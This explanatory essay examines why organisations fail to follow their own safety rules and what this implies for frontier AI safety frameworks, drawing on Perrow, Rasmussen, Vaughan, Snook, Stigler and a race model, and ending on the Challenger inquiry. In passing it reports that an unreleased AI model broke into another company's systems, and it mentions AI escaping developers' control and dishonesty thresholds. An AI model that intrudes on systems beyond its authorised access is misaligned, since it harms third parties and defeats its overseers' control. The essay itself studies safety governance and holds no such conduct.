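# How organisations fail under pressure, and what this means for AI safety plans that rely on them

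## What a safety plan assumes about the people who carry it out

An AI safety plan is a stated set of steps by which a company, government or research group intends to keep AI systems from causing severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon or escaping their developers' control. Most published plans come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These plans usually take the form of a frontier safety framework, in which the company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that also tests frontier models. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish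 and comply with a framework.

Several groups carry out the rules. Staff at the developer run the tests and write up the results. Executives decide how to respond, sometimes overseen by a board. In the frameworks that METR compared, OpenAI's chief executive (or a delegate) makes the final decision on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, while at Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board decides. Outside evaluators check some of the testing. A few of them, called embedded evaluators, now work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has begun working with some, as its chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Regulators receive reports and in some places can demand more. Academic and non-profit research groups devise tests and publicly debate what the tests measure.

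At each of these points the plan rests on an institutional assumption, which is an often unstated claim that some person or body will act as the plan says. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies should disclose both the trigger for an action and the decision process that leads from a warning to that action. It is easy to find companies that disclose little about this process. Meta, for example, names "a leadership team" that will ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release, but discloses little about how the team will decide.

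### Missing the danger, or finding it and carrying on

A safety plan can fail technically, when a test misses a danger, or organisationally, when a test finds the danger and nobody acts. Testers will underestimate a model's capabilities if they do not try hard enough to draw them out, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Better tests do not help when a company fails to act on the results because they sit in a queue, an executive judges the risk acceptable, or the launch is days away.

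In practice, technical and organisational failures overlap. Suppose a team asks for four weeks to examine a model and gets four days. It may well miss something, and the miss will look like a technical failure in the write-up, although the schedule caused it.

### One rule in seven links

Many developer promises are if-then commitments. In a typical example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer promises to add stronger security, controls on release and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The strictest version is to stop training if a model crosses a danger threshold. METR compared twelve frameworks and found some form of this rule in eight. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment whenever it met a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI promised to halt further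 development of a model at its "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. NVIDIA mentioned only mechanisms to pause "when necessary". Amazon had no such rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that Amazon commits to withholding a dangerous model from release but not to pausing development.

These rules seldom depend on a model's capabilities alone. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two thresholds in sequence. At the first, a model becomes capable enough to need safeguards. At the second, the developer decides whether, with those safeguards in place, it can acceptably release the model or train it further. Someone therefore has to judge how dangerous the model is, and then whether the safeguards are adequate.

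For an outsider to be able to rely on the stopping rule, seven things have to happen:

1. Someone runs the test.
2. Someone reads the result correctly.
3. The result reaches the person who can decide.
4. That person orders a stop.
5. Staff obey.
6. The stop holds while rivals continue.
7. An outsider can check it.

All seven assumptions have to hold together, which can be unlikely even when each one is likely on its own. One way to test a plan is to give each assumption a rough probability.

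Before a test can be run, someone has to notice that it is due. Anthropic's 2025 rules required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, which meant either a fourfold increase on the company's measure of effective computing power or six months' worth of accumulated improvements. Interpreting the result is harder because it is rarely a clear yes, and when a rule covers only that case, someone has to decide what to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers announced they could not rule out that further evaluation would show a model to be over a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI had "preliminary evidence" that its forthcoming Astra model "may meet" the Critical level for cyberattack capability, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

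In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since set target times for the middle steps. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, the safety, security and research teams are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is useful because no one has to prove that the alarm is real before the work stops. The company can also halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* by the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026), but this doesn't shorten the time someone takes to give the instruction.

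Stopping the company's next flagship model is also a much bigger decision than stopping one misbehaving workload, and decisions that big can pass through people with a stake in the outcome. At Amazon, the team that finds a model over the threshold reports to the chief security officer, a lawyer and the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of its board sit above the staff who assess the safeguards, but the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that they "may" review and oversee the staff's determinations, without specifying when they must.

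Rivals are another source of pressure. Late in 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, and says no incident prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers keep comparable standards. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are evidence that a company can keep to a stop for some weeks despite competition. No company has yet had to keep to one for a year, so we don't know whether it would.

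OpenAI's complaint also shows why outside checking belongs in the chain. A stop can work without outside observers, but a competitor has little reason to match a stop it cannot see. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists things a developer could disclose before a large training run, including the expected start and end dates, the computing power, the expected capability level and the plan for monitoring risks during the run. An outsider with that information could at least notice a run that had continued past its stated limits. At present, most checking depends on the developer's consent. In METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its evaluations, those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are labelled "Partnership". The label "No company involvement" appears beside models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download.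 Anthropic has moved slightly towards giving up the choice of its own examiner. According to its log of policy changes, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the ordinary management, can request external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

### Names for the usual troubles

Accident researchers have names for the ways such chains fail. *Organisational drift* is the gradual movement of daily practice away from written rules, in steps that each seem reasonable. For example, café staff who should log the fridge temperature every two hours start logging it twice a shift, then once, and eventually fill in the whole week's sheet on Friday. If they stop seeing this as a lapse because no customer has fallen ill, that is *normalisation of deviance*. Mengesha expects AI monitoring without steady investment to decay in a similar way, into periodic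 check-ins that give no early warning.

*Production pressure* is the influence of schedule, cost and competition on safety decisions. For example, a roofer might work without his harness to finish before it rains. This pressure most obviously affects the order to stop, but it can also shorten the testing.

*Structural secrecy* is harder to spot. Division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from people who could act on it, even though nobody is hiding it. For example, a bus driver notices that a child never has a coat, the school cook that he pockets bread, and his teacher that he falls asleep in class, but nobody knows that he is in trouble. A test result can fail to reach a chief executive in the same way.

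*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry uses its influence to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. It doesn't require bribery. For example, a building inspector in a small town might go easy on the town's only builder in the hope of getting a job with him.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as driving through a red light at an empty junction. The driver may conclude that he should pay more attention, or that the light at that junction doesn't matter much, and the second conclusion leads to further drift.

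*Common-cause failure* means that several safeguards fail at once for the same reason, as when someone loses a bag that holds both their key and the spare. If a developer's safety team, board and outside evaluator all work from the same test results, an error in those results defeats all three safeguards.

### Broken, rewritten, or followed in vain

A company breaks the stopping rule if it knows its model is over the threshold and keeps training it. This is the simplest kind of failure to describe, and someone with access to the facts could determine whether it happened.

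It is harder to judge a company that rewrites its safety commitments. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it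 cannot commit to the latter alone. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise by changing its commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee defending the change, says the policy always allowed for revision, including if other developers did not follow suit. It grants that readers could easily take the policy as binding. A critic in the post's LessWrong discussion replies that the old text read as unconditional and that moving to a conditional rule is a massive change. Both can be right, because Anthropic may have followed its amendment procedure to the letter while outsiders who had counted on the pause still lost it.

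*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A company with a weaker rule may therefore still stop, but at its own discretion. Rewrites don't always loosen the rules, either. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal) reports that OpenAI presents the current revision of its framework as part of a tightening of standards. The timing is still a concern, because the company is redrawing its thresholds as its models approach or cross them, and only a comparison of the old and new texts can show whether the new thresholds are stricter.

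Finally, a rule can fail to prevent harm even when everyone follows it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the older frameworks focused mainly on the release of finished models and less on what happens while a company develops them, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so following a rule about releases perfectly would not have prevented the break-in. A threshold can also be too lenient. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK one of its criteria for deploying a system. A model that is dishonest in 49 cases out of 100 would meet that criterion, however strictly the company enforced it.

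### What different kinds of evidence can settle

No single kind of evidence can establish how often any of this happens. Theories of organisations give reasons to expect a given link to fail. Accident inquiries can show in great detail how a warning got lost inside one organisation, but because they start from disasters, they cannot show how many others had the same habits and avoided one. Field studies of high-reliability organisations, which have far fewer serious accidents than their hazardous operations would suggest, can show that dependable conduct is possible and what it looks like on an ordinary day. They are less able to show what produced it. Experiments on warnings, audits and inspections are better at isolating causes, but usually at stakes far below those of frontier AI.

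AI companies' record on their promises shows most directly whether developers do what they have written down, but it goes back only to 2023. Incident reports and insiders' accounts can show what happened behind a published framework, but companies write many of the reports themselves, and the insiders who speak up are not a random sample of the staff. Governments' records help show whether public oversight catches what companies miss or let pass. An organisational stress test is an exercise or analysis to work out what a plan achieves when named people or bodies fail to act as it assumes. It can use all of these findings to identify the links on which a particular plan most depends.

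## Theories of why organisations depart from their own rules

Sociologists and engineers who study accidents have mostly tried to explain how honest, careful people end up in dangerous situations. Economists have mostly tried to explain why people who understand a rule may find they are better off breaking it. A safety plan can fail in either way. The two kinds of explanation lead to different remedies, some of which interfere with each other.

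### Accidents that the design makes inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, and published it as *Normal Accidents* in 1984. He argued that plants full of safety devices still have serious accidents because something small is always going wrong in a large plant, and in some plants these small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, faster than anyone can work out what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because the design of the system makes them inevitable, even though they can be very rare.

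Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. *Interactive complexity* is the degree to which parts can affect each other in ways that the operators did not plan and cannot easily see. If one station on an assembly line stops, cars pile up behind it and anyone can see why. In a nuclear plant, water from one system can leak into the air line that controls another, and the operators have to infer this from instruments, some of which may be wrong. Coupling is tight when "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items", a definition that the essay *when accidents are normal* quotes from Perrow's book. An assembly line can stop for an hour while someone works out what went wrong, but a reactor core keeps producing heat after the operators shut it down.

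People can usually manage a system that has only one of these properties. A university is complex, but a department that gets its timetable wrong has weeks to fix it. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in few and familiar ways. Nuclear plants have both properties, and Perrow thought this placed conflicting demands on their managers. Complexity calls for giving the operators on the spot freedom to investigate, while tight coupling calls for everyone to carry out a rehearsed response at once and without argument. No organisation can fully do both, so better management can only help so much.

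Extra safeguards can make things worse, because each is one more part that can fail or interfere with the others. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor near Detroit melted after a metal plate that the builders had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. Safeguards also change what people do, as when a captain with radar sails faster through fog.

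Perrow's theory predicts that complex, tightly coupled systems will keep having serious accidents however hard their operators try. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), an entry on a US government patient safety site, gives a stronger version, in which a major accident in such a system becomes more likely over time. Decades of operation without a major accident would count against the theory, as would evidence that complex plants have no more accidents than simple ones. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations believe they have found some counterexamples.

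Perrow's remedy is to simplify systems and loosen their coupling. He thought air traffic control had done this through better organisation and some technical fixes, so a system's place on the two axes can change. He wanted society to give up systems that nobody can simplify and whose accidents would be catastrophic, including nuclear power and nuclear weapons. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a critique by systems-safety researchers, accepts that he identified real difficulties but finds him unnecessarily pessimistic about dealing with them.

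### How safe practice wears away

Perrow's theory is mainly about systems that are dangerous from the start, and it has less to offer on systems that start out safe and get worse. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who spent decades on industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, tried to explain this decline. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, starts from the fact that people practically never follow rules to the letter. Whoever writes an instruction usually has one task in mind, while the worker has several tasks and too little time. This is why civil servants can go on strike by working to rule. Even nuclear operators modify their instructions, and Rasmussen considers their violations quite rational given the workload. After an accident, an investigator will therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, but would probably have found rule-breaking on any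 other day too.

Rasmussen pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and the operation is unsafe beyond the third. Inside the space, people keep trying small variations in how they do things, which he compares to the jostling of gas molecules. Overall, the work moves towards the boundary of safe performance, because managers push away from bankruptcy and staff look for ways to save effort.

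Suppose a software team has to run ten checks before each release and notices that two of them have never caught anything. The team drops those two, which saves a day. Nothing bad follows, so next quarter it looks for a third to drop. Monthly accounts show how close the company is to losing money, and staff know when they are overworked, but the team may have no way to see how close it is to an unsafe release.

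Layers of protection make the boundary even harder to see. If one person skips a check, the other layers hold and nothing happens. How much that person can safely skip depends on what everyone else has skipped, which they usually don't know. Rasmussen therefore expects layered defences to degenerate systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. He applies this to the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each economised within their own department, and the combined effect was that one ordinary slip could sink the ship. He argues that if someone had prevented that slip, a different one would very likely have caused the accident later.

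The model predicts that practice will drift towards the safety boundary, but not how soon. It would count against the model if practice stayed put for years under heavy cost pressure with nobody pushing the other way, or if major accidents turned out to be coincidences of unrelated faults. Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help much, because people adapt to them, as drivers may when they get better brakes. Safety campaigns push practice back from the boundary, but only while they last. He prefers to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and let them practise coping there.

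Rasmussen's workers often know that they have departed from the written rules, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that an organisation can get into the same trouble while obeying its rules. She studied the decisions that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. She expected to find misconduct, because a presidential commission had reported that managers at NASA, the American space agency, broke rules to keep to their schedule. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts that in the thirteenth month of her research she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had complied. For instance, they had repeatedly "waived" a constraint on launching, which the commission took to mean that they ignored it, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that an extra review had taken place.

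Vaughan found the same five steps again and again in the records. A shuttle came back with unexpected damage to a rubber seal, staff officially acknowledged a possible danger, engineers analysed the evidence, engineers and managers together accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next case. If reviewers accept anything up to 20% worse than the last case, then after five rounds they could be accepting about two and a half times the original damage without ever having approved an increase of more than 20%.

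She gives three reasons why this could go on for years. The first is the cycle itself, which she calls the "production of culture" because each round strengthened a shared belief that the risk was acceptable. The second is the "culture of production", which made compromises between cost, schedule and safety feel like ordinary engineering to engineers and managers alike. Even the word "catastrophe" had lost its force, because it was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts. The third is structural secrecy, which kept others from noticing. A day of arguments at the lowest level of review was reduced to two pages and ten minutes by the top level, and outside inspectors heard only about problems that NASA's own engineers had classed as serious.

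If Vaughan is right, an auditor who checks whether staff followed procedure will find nothing wrong. Evidence against Vaughan's theory would include a record in which anomalies usually led to tighter standards, or documents showing that staff knew the risk exceeded their own limits and hid it, which is roughly what the commission believed had happened. A frontier developer could fall into the same cycle if it judges each model's risk mainly by comparison with the last one it released.

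Scott Snook, a United States Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, described another way organisations come to depart from their rules in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, points out that a radar aircraft was controlling both flights. Snook attributes the accident to *practical drift*, which his publisher, Princeton University Press, summarises as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

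Drift from the rules starts when planners write them for the worst case, in which every unit depends on every other. On most days the units hardly interact, so the rules seem excessive and each unit adapts them to its own work. Newcomers learn the adapted rules as normal. When the units eventually do depend on each other, each acts as though the others were still following the original rules.

In Iraq, the written order barred all aircraft from the no-fly zone until fighters had swept it, but helicopter crews had got used to going in first. Inside the zone, they stayed on the radio frequency meant for flights outside it and used the wrong identification code. Controllers on the radar aircraft had come to treat the helicopters as nobody's particular responsibility. The fighter pilots expected to find no friendly aircraft and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. These habits had caused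 no visible harm in the about three years the operation had been running.

In Iraq, several groups departed from an unchanged written rule in different ways, whereas at NASA the standard itself changed and everyone followed it. Evidence that units still followed a rarely needed rule closely after years of quiet would weaken Snook's account, which implies that all the groups should rehearse such rules together. A developer's stopping rule is a good candidate for practical drift, because it needs several teams to act at once and may go unused for years.

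### Would these accounts fit any accident?

A common criticism of these theories is that they explain too much. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist of industrial disasters, argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that Perrow never says precisely how to measure complexity or coupling. An analyst who already knows that a plant blew up can easily decide that it was complex and tightly coupled. Drift is even easier to find, because if people almost never follow rules to the letter, as Rasmussen says, investigators will find a gap between rule and practice after almost every accident.

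Snook explains the Black Hawk accident separately at the level of individuals, groups and the whole organisation, then combines the levels in his theory of practical drift. Leveson and colleagues explain it as a lack of adequate control at each level of the system. All of these accounts may be true, but because the accident fits them all, we can't use it to choose between them.

Perrow replied in the 1990s that Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger* were not normal accidents, and blamed leaders who had not tried very hard. So the theory doesn't fit everything, but it may fit very little, which was another of Hopkins's complaints. A better reply is to measure complexity first and count accidents afterwards. Frederick Wolf did this in 2001 for a sample of American oil refineries, and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous material. This supports part of the theory,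 although a complex refinery also has more equipment that can leak, and the finding doesn't show that accidents are inevitable.

Vaughan has a good reply too. She worked from documents written before the accident, and had to give up her original hypothesis because of what she found in them. But she chose the case because it ended in disaster, and she also found that the phrase "acceptable risk" appeared in the engineering charts for other shuttle parts throughout the programme. NASA had a written procedure for accepting such risks, since nobody can fly an experimental vehicle without accepting some. The great majority of the risks it accepted led to no disaster. So knowing that an organisation reviews and accepts anomalies tells us little about whether it is heading for disaster. We would also have to know whether its standard for accepting them was moving, and how far.

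An organisation can measure this while nothing has gone wrong. Rasmussen recommends working out in advance who controls each hazard, what they are trying to achieve and what they can see of the hazard's actual state. Someone could repeat the exercise every six months and check whether practice had moved in the direction he predicts. Until more studies of this kind exist, the accident theories are much more useful for deciding where to look than for estimating the odds of failure.

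### What industries want from regulators

Unlike the accident theories, in which nobody wants the accident, the incentive theories begin with people who get more or less what they want. The Chicago economist George Stigler claims in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates primarily for the industry's benefit.

His argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which an industry can use to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (as butter producers would like to do with margarine) or fix prices. Keeping competitors out is often worth more than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

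Voters put up with regulation that favours an industry because each of them loses so little. Stigler put the cost of the American quotas on imported oil at 5 billion dollars a year or more, about 25 dollars for each inhabitant. Hardly anyone will study oil policy to save 25 dollars, but an oil refiner will spend a great deal to keep the quotas. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, and the public barely notices. Industries therefore get favourable regulation from political parties in exchange for votes and money.

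Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, especially where they carried freight over short distances and lorries could compete, while farmers who owned lorries wanted high limits. He found that limits were higher in states with more farm lorries, longer rail hauls and better roads. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled lorries, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. The link with road quality doesn't help his case much, since he included it to represent the public's concern about road damage.

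A second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, produced weaker support. Stigler expected larger and more urban occupations to be licensed earlier. Nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, but he admits that the results "are not robust". The article's sweeping opening claim therefore rests on rather modest evidence. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket, an online publication of the Stigler Center in Chicago, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

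On Stigler's theory, criticising a railway commission for favouring railways is as pointless as criticising a grocer for selling groceries. He thought that to get a different commission, reformers would have to change who supports it politically and reward the commissioners for something other than their services to the industry.

George Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but it has become the usual name for his idea. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think people now use it far too freely. They define capture as regulation moving consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's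 *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured*, 2016). Under this definition, anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry caused the move.

Much of the usual evidence fails this test. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) discuss a much-quoted letter of 1892 in which a corporate lawyer told a railway president that the new railway commission would come round to the railways' view as it got older. The letter is a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome, so it is no evidence that the commission did come round. They also discuss an economist who noticed that large textile firms stopped opposing a rule on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it, and inferred that the firms liked the rule because it kept newcomers out. The rule might equally have survived through inertia,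 because American law is hard to change, or because the public supported it.

Their test may be too strict. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, reports that they admit probably no case meets it without controversy. The Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s comes closest. In the book's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter draw a distinction that is easier to use. They call capture "strong" when the regulation does the public net harm, and "weak" when it does some good but less than it could. They suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is much less common. The distinction matters for the remedy, because abolishing a weakly captured regulator would leave the public worse off.

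An AI company that lobbies for a licensing scheme may want safety, protection from new competitors, or both. Stigler's theory is a reason to look closely at who would bear the scheme's costs, but the company's support for the scheme proves nothing either way under Carpenter and Moss's test.

### Effort follows measurement

Incentives also work inside a company. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), modelled an employee who has several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. She can raise the scores by taking time away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

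Suppose an engineer is content to work 40 hours a week for a flat salary, and doesn't mind how she divides them between preparing a release and checking that it is safe. The value of her work to the company is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other, since neither task is worth anything without the other. Her manager asks for 20 hours of each, which gives a value of 400. The company then offers a bonus for each hour on the release, because it can see progress on the release but can't see careful checking. The bonus leads her to work 50 hours, all on the release, and the value of her work falls to 0. Even if she still spends 4 of those hours checking out of conscience, the value is 46 times 4, or 184, which is less than half of what it was when she worked 10 fewer hours.

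Paying for checking as well works only if the company can measure how carefully it is done. Paying for each completed check will produce many checks, but they may not be careful. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an important task is hard to measure, the employer may do best to weaken the rewards for other tasks, even those it measures perfectly, and in some cases to pay a flat salary. The employer can also divide the jobs, so that one employee does the measurable work for a bonus and another does the checking for a salary.

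The model depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If work on one also helps the other, as writing clear code makes both releasing and checking easier, a reward for the first can increase the second. The model also leaves out much of what makes people conscientious, so it probably overstates how completely a bonus drives out careful work in a team that cares about safety. It would be wrong about a company where stronger rewards for speed left the quality of checking unchanged, but this is hard to establish because nobody can measure the checking.

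### Why a promise to stop loses its hold

Executives have incentives as well, and the strongest may come from rival companies. In *Racing to the precipice*, first circulated in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level the winner chose. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much the team minds losing.

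Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the leader be ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − *d*. Winning in this way is worth almost *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So the follower will overtake if

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader is therefore limited to a safety level of *d*/*e* (or 1, if *d*/*e* is above 1). With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and a lead (*d*) of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

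One can add a promise to the paper's model, which doesn't include one. Suppose that years earlier both teams promised full safety, and meant it. With the lead at 0.1, both do much better if both keep the promise. The leader then gets 1 and the follower 0.5, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 if they race. But the follower can get almost 0.9 by cutting its safety to just under 0.9 while the leader stays at 1. The leader can work this out too, and cuts first. The teams gave up nothing when they made the promise, but by the time it matters they know how close the race is, and neither can rely on the other. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when the people who made it no longer want to carry it out when the time comes. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause.

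More teams and more enmity increase the danger. More surprisingly, so does information in the paper's model, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut corners. In one case, two teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5. If neither team knows its own position or its rival's, the equations give full safety and no disasters. If both know the exact standings, the average chance of disaster is about 42%.

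This is a problem for proposals that developers should disclose more about their training runs, but the harmful information in the model is about capability. Two companies that could verify each other's safety measures might reach an agreement they could not reach otherwise, and the model does not include agreements. It also leaves out laws, customers who prefer safe products, and any later race in which a team could suffer for having cheated. If a leading developer kept to a burdensome rule with a hostile rival close behind, that would be evidence against the model. The short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are weak evidence against it.

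### Where the remedies conflict

Suppose a developer adds a second team of reviewers in case the first misses a dangerous test result. If each team misses one danger in ten, independently of the other, both will miss only one in a hundred. Rasmussen would expect each team to relax because the other is there. If each then misses three in ten, both will miss nine in a hundred, which is hardly better than one careful team. Vaughan would ask whether both teams read the same results. If they do, and the results are misleading for five dangers in a hundred, both teams will miss at least those five, however careful they are. Perrow would add that two teams can misunderstand each other, for instance when each thinks the other will raise the alarm. A second team can still be worth having, but mainly when it has its own evidence and doesn't know what the first concluded.

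Perrow's remedy is looser coupling, which would mean leaving slack in the schedule, such as a month between the last test result and the earliest possible release. The month gives people time to notice that something is wrong, but in the race model it also gives a rival time to catch up, so a company will find slack hardest to keep when the race is closest.

Two other theories raise problems for Rasmussen's wish to make the boundary visible. Perrow argues that nobody can know in advance where the boundary is in a very complex system. The multitask model predicts that if a company turns its best guess into a number, such as a maximum failure rate on a test, staff will work on the number and neglect whatever it leaves out. Rasmussen accepts that people will work close to a visible boundary, but he thinks this may still be safer than a wide margin that shrinks unpredictably under pressure.

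Theorists disagree most sharply over whether to change an organisation's culture or its pay. If Vaughan is right, different bonuses would have done little about the seal on the shuttle, because the engineers sincerely believed that it was safe to fly. But a stronger safety culture does little about an executive who understands the danger and stands to make a fortune from the launch. Stigler would consider appeals to that executive's conscience useless. A company that misdiagnoses the problem can spend years on the wrong remedy, and outsiders may be unable to tell a sincere mistake from a risk taken knowingly for profit without seeing the company's files.

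Several of the theories support some of the same measures, such as a reviewer who sees the raw test results instead of a summary, compares them with a standard set years ago instead of with the last release, and is paid the same whether or not the model ships. These measures don't change what a rival company does. If the race model is even roughly right, the chief executive may still feel unable to stop when such a reviewer recommends it, and the remedy has to be an agreement or a law that also binds the rival.

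## What accident inquiries found

After a disaster, investigators usually see far more than outsiders could beforehand. They can read internal memos, question the people who wrote them, and compare what witnesses remember with what they wrote at the time. Official inquiries are therefore some of the best evidence on whether warnings existed, who received them and what those people decided.

### *Challenger*: proof that it would fail

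The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas burned through. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced warnings about the joint back to 1977.

In 1977 a pressure test showed that a joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets opened under load, although Morton Thiokol, the company that designed it, had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch chief sent memos to more senior managers in 1978 and 1979, and investigators found no reply. When the O-rings that sealed the joint came back from flights partly burned, NASA and Thiokol increased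 the amount of damage they would accept. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on launching, then waived it for six flights in a row.

On the day before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. Thiokol's engineers had no flight experience of the seals below 53°F (12°C), and on a conference call that evening the company recommended waiting for warmer weather. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

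Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice-president then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation not to launch. Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

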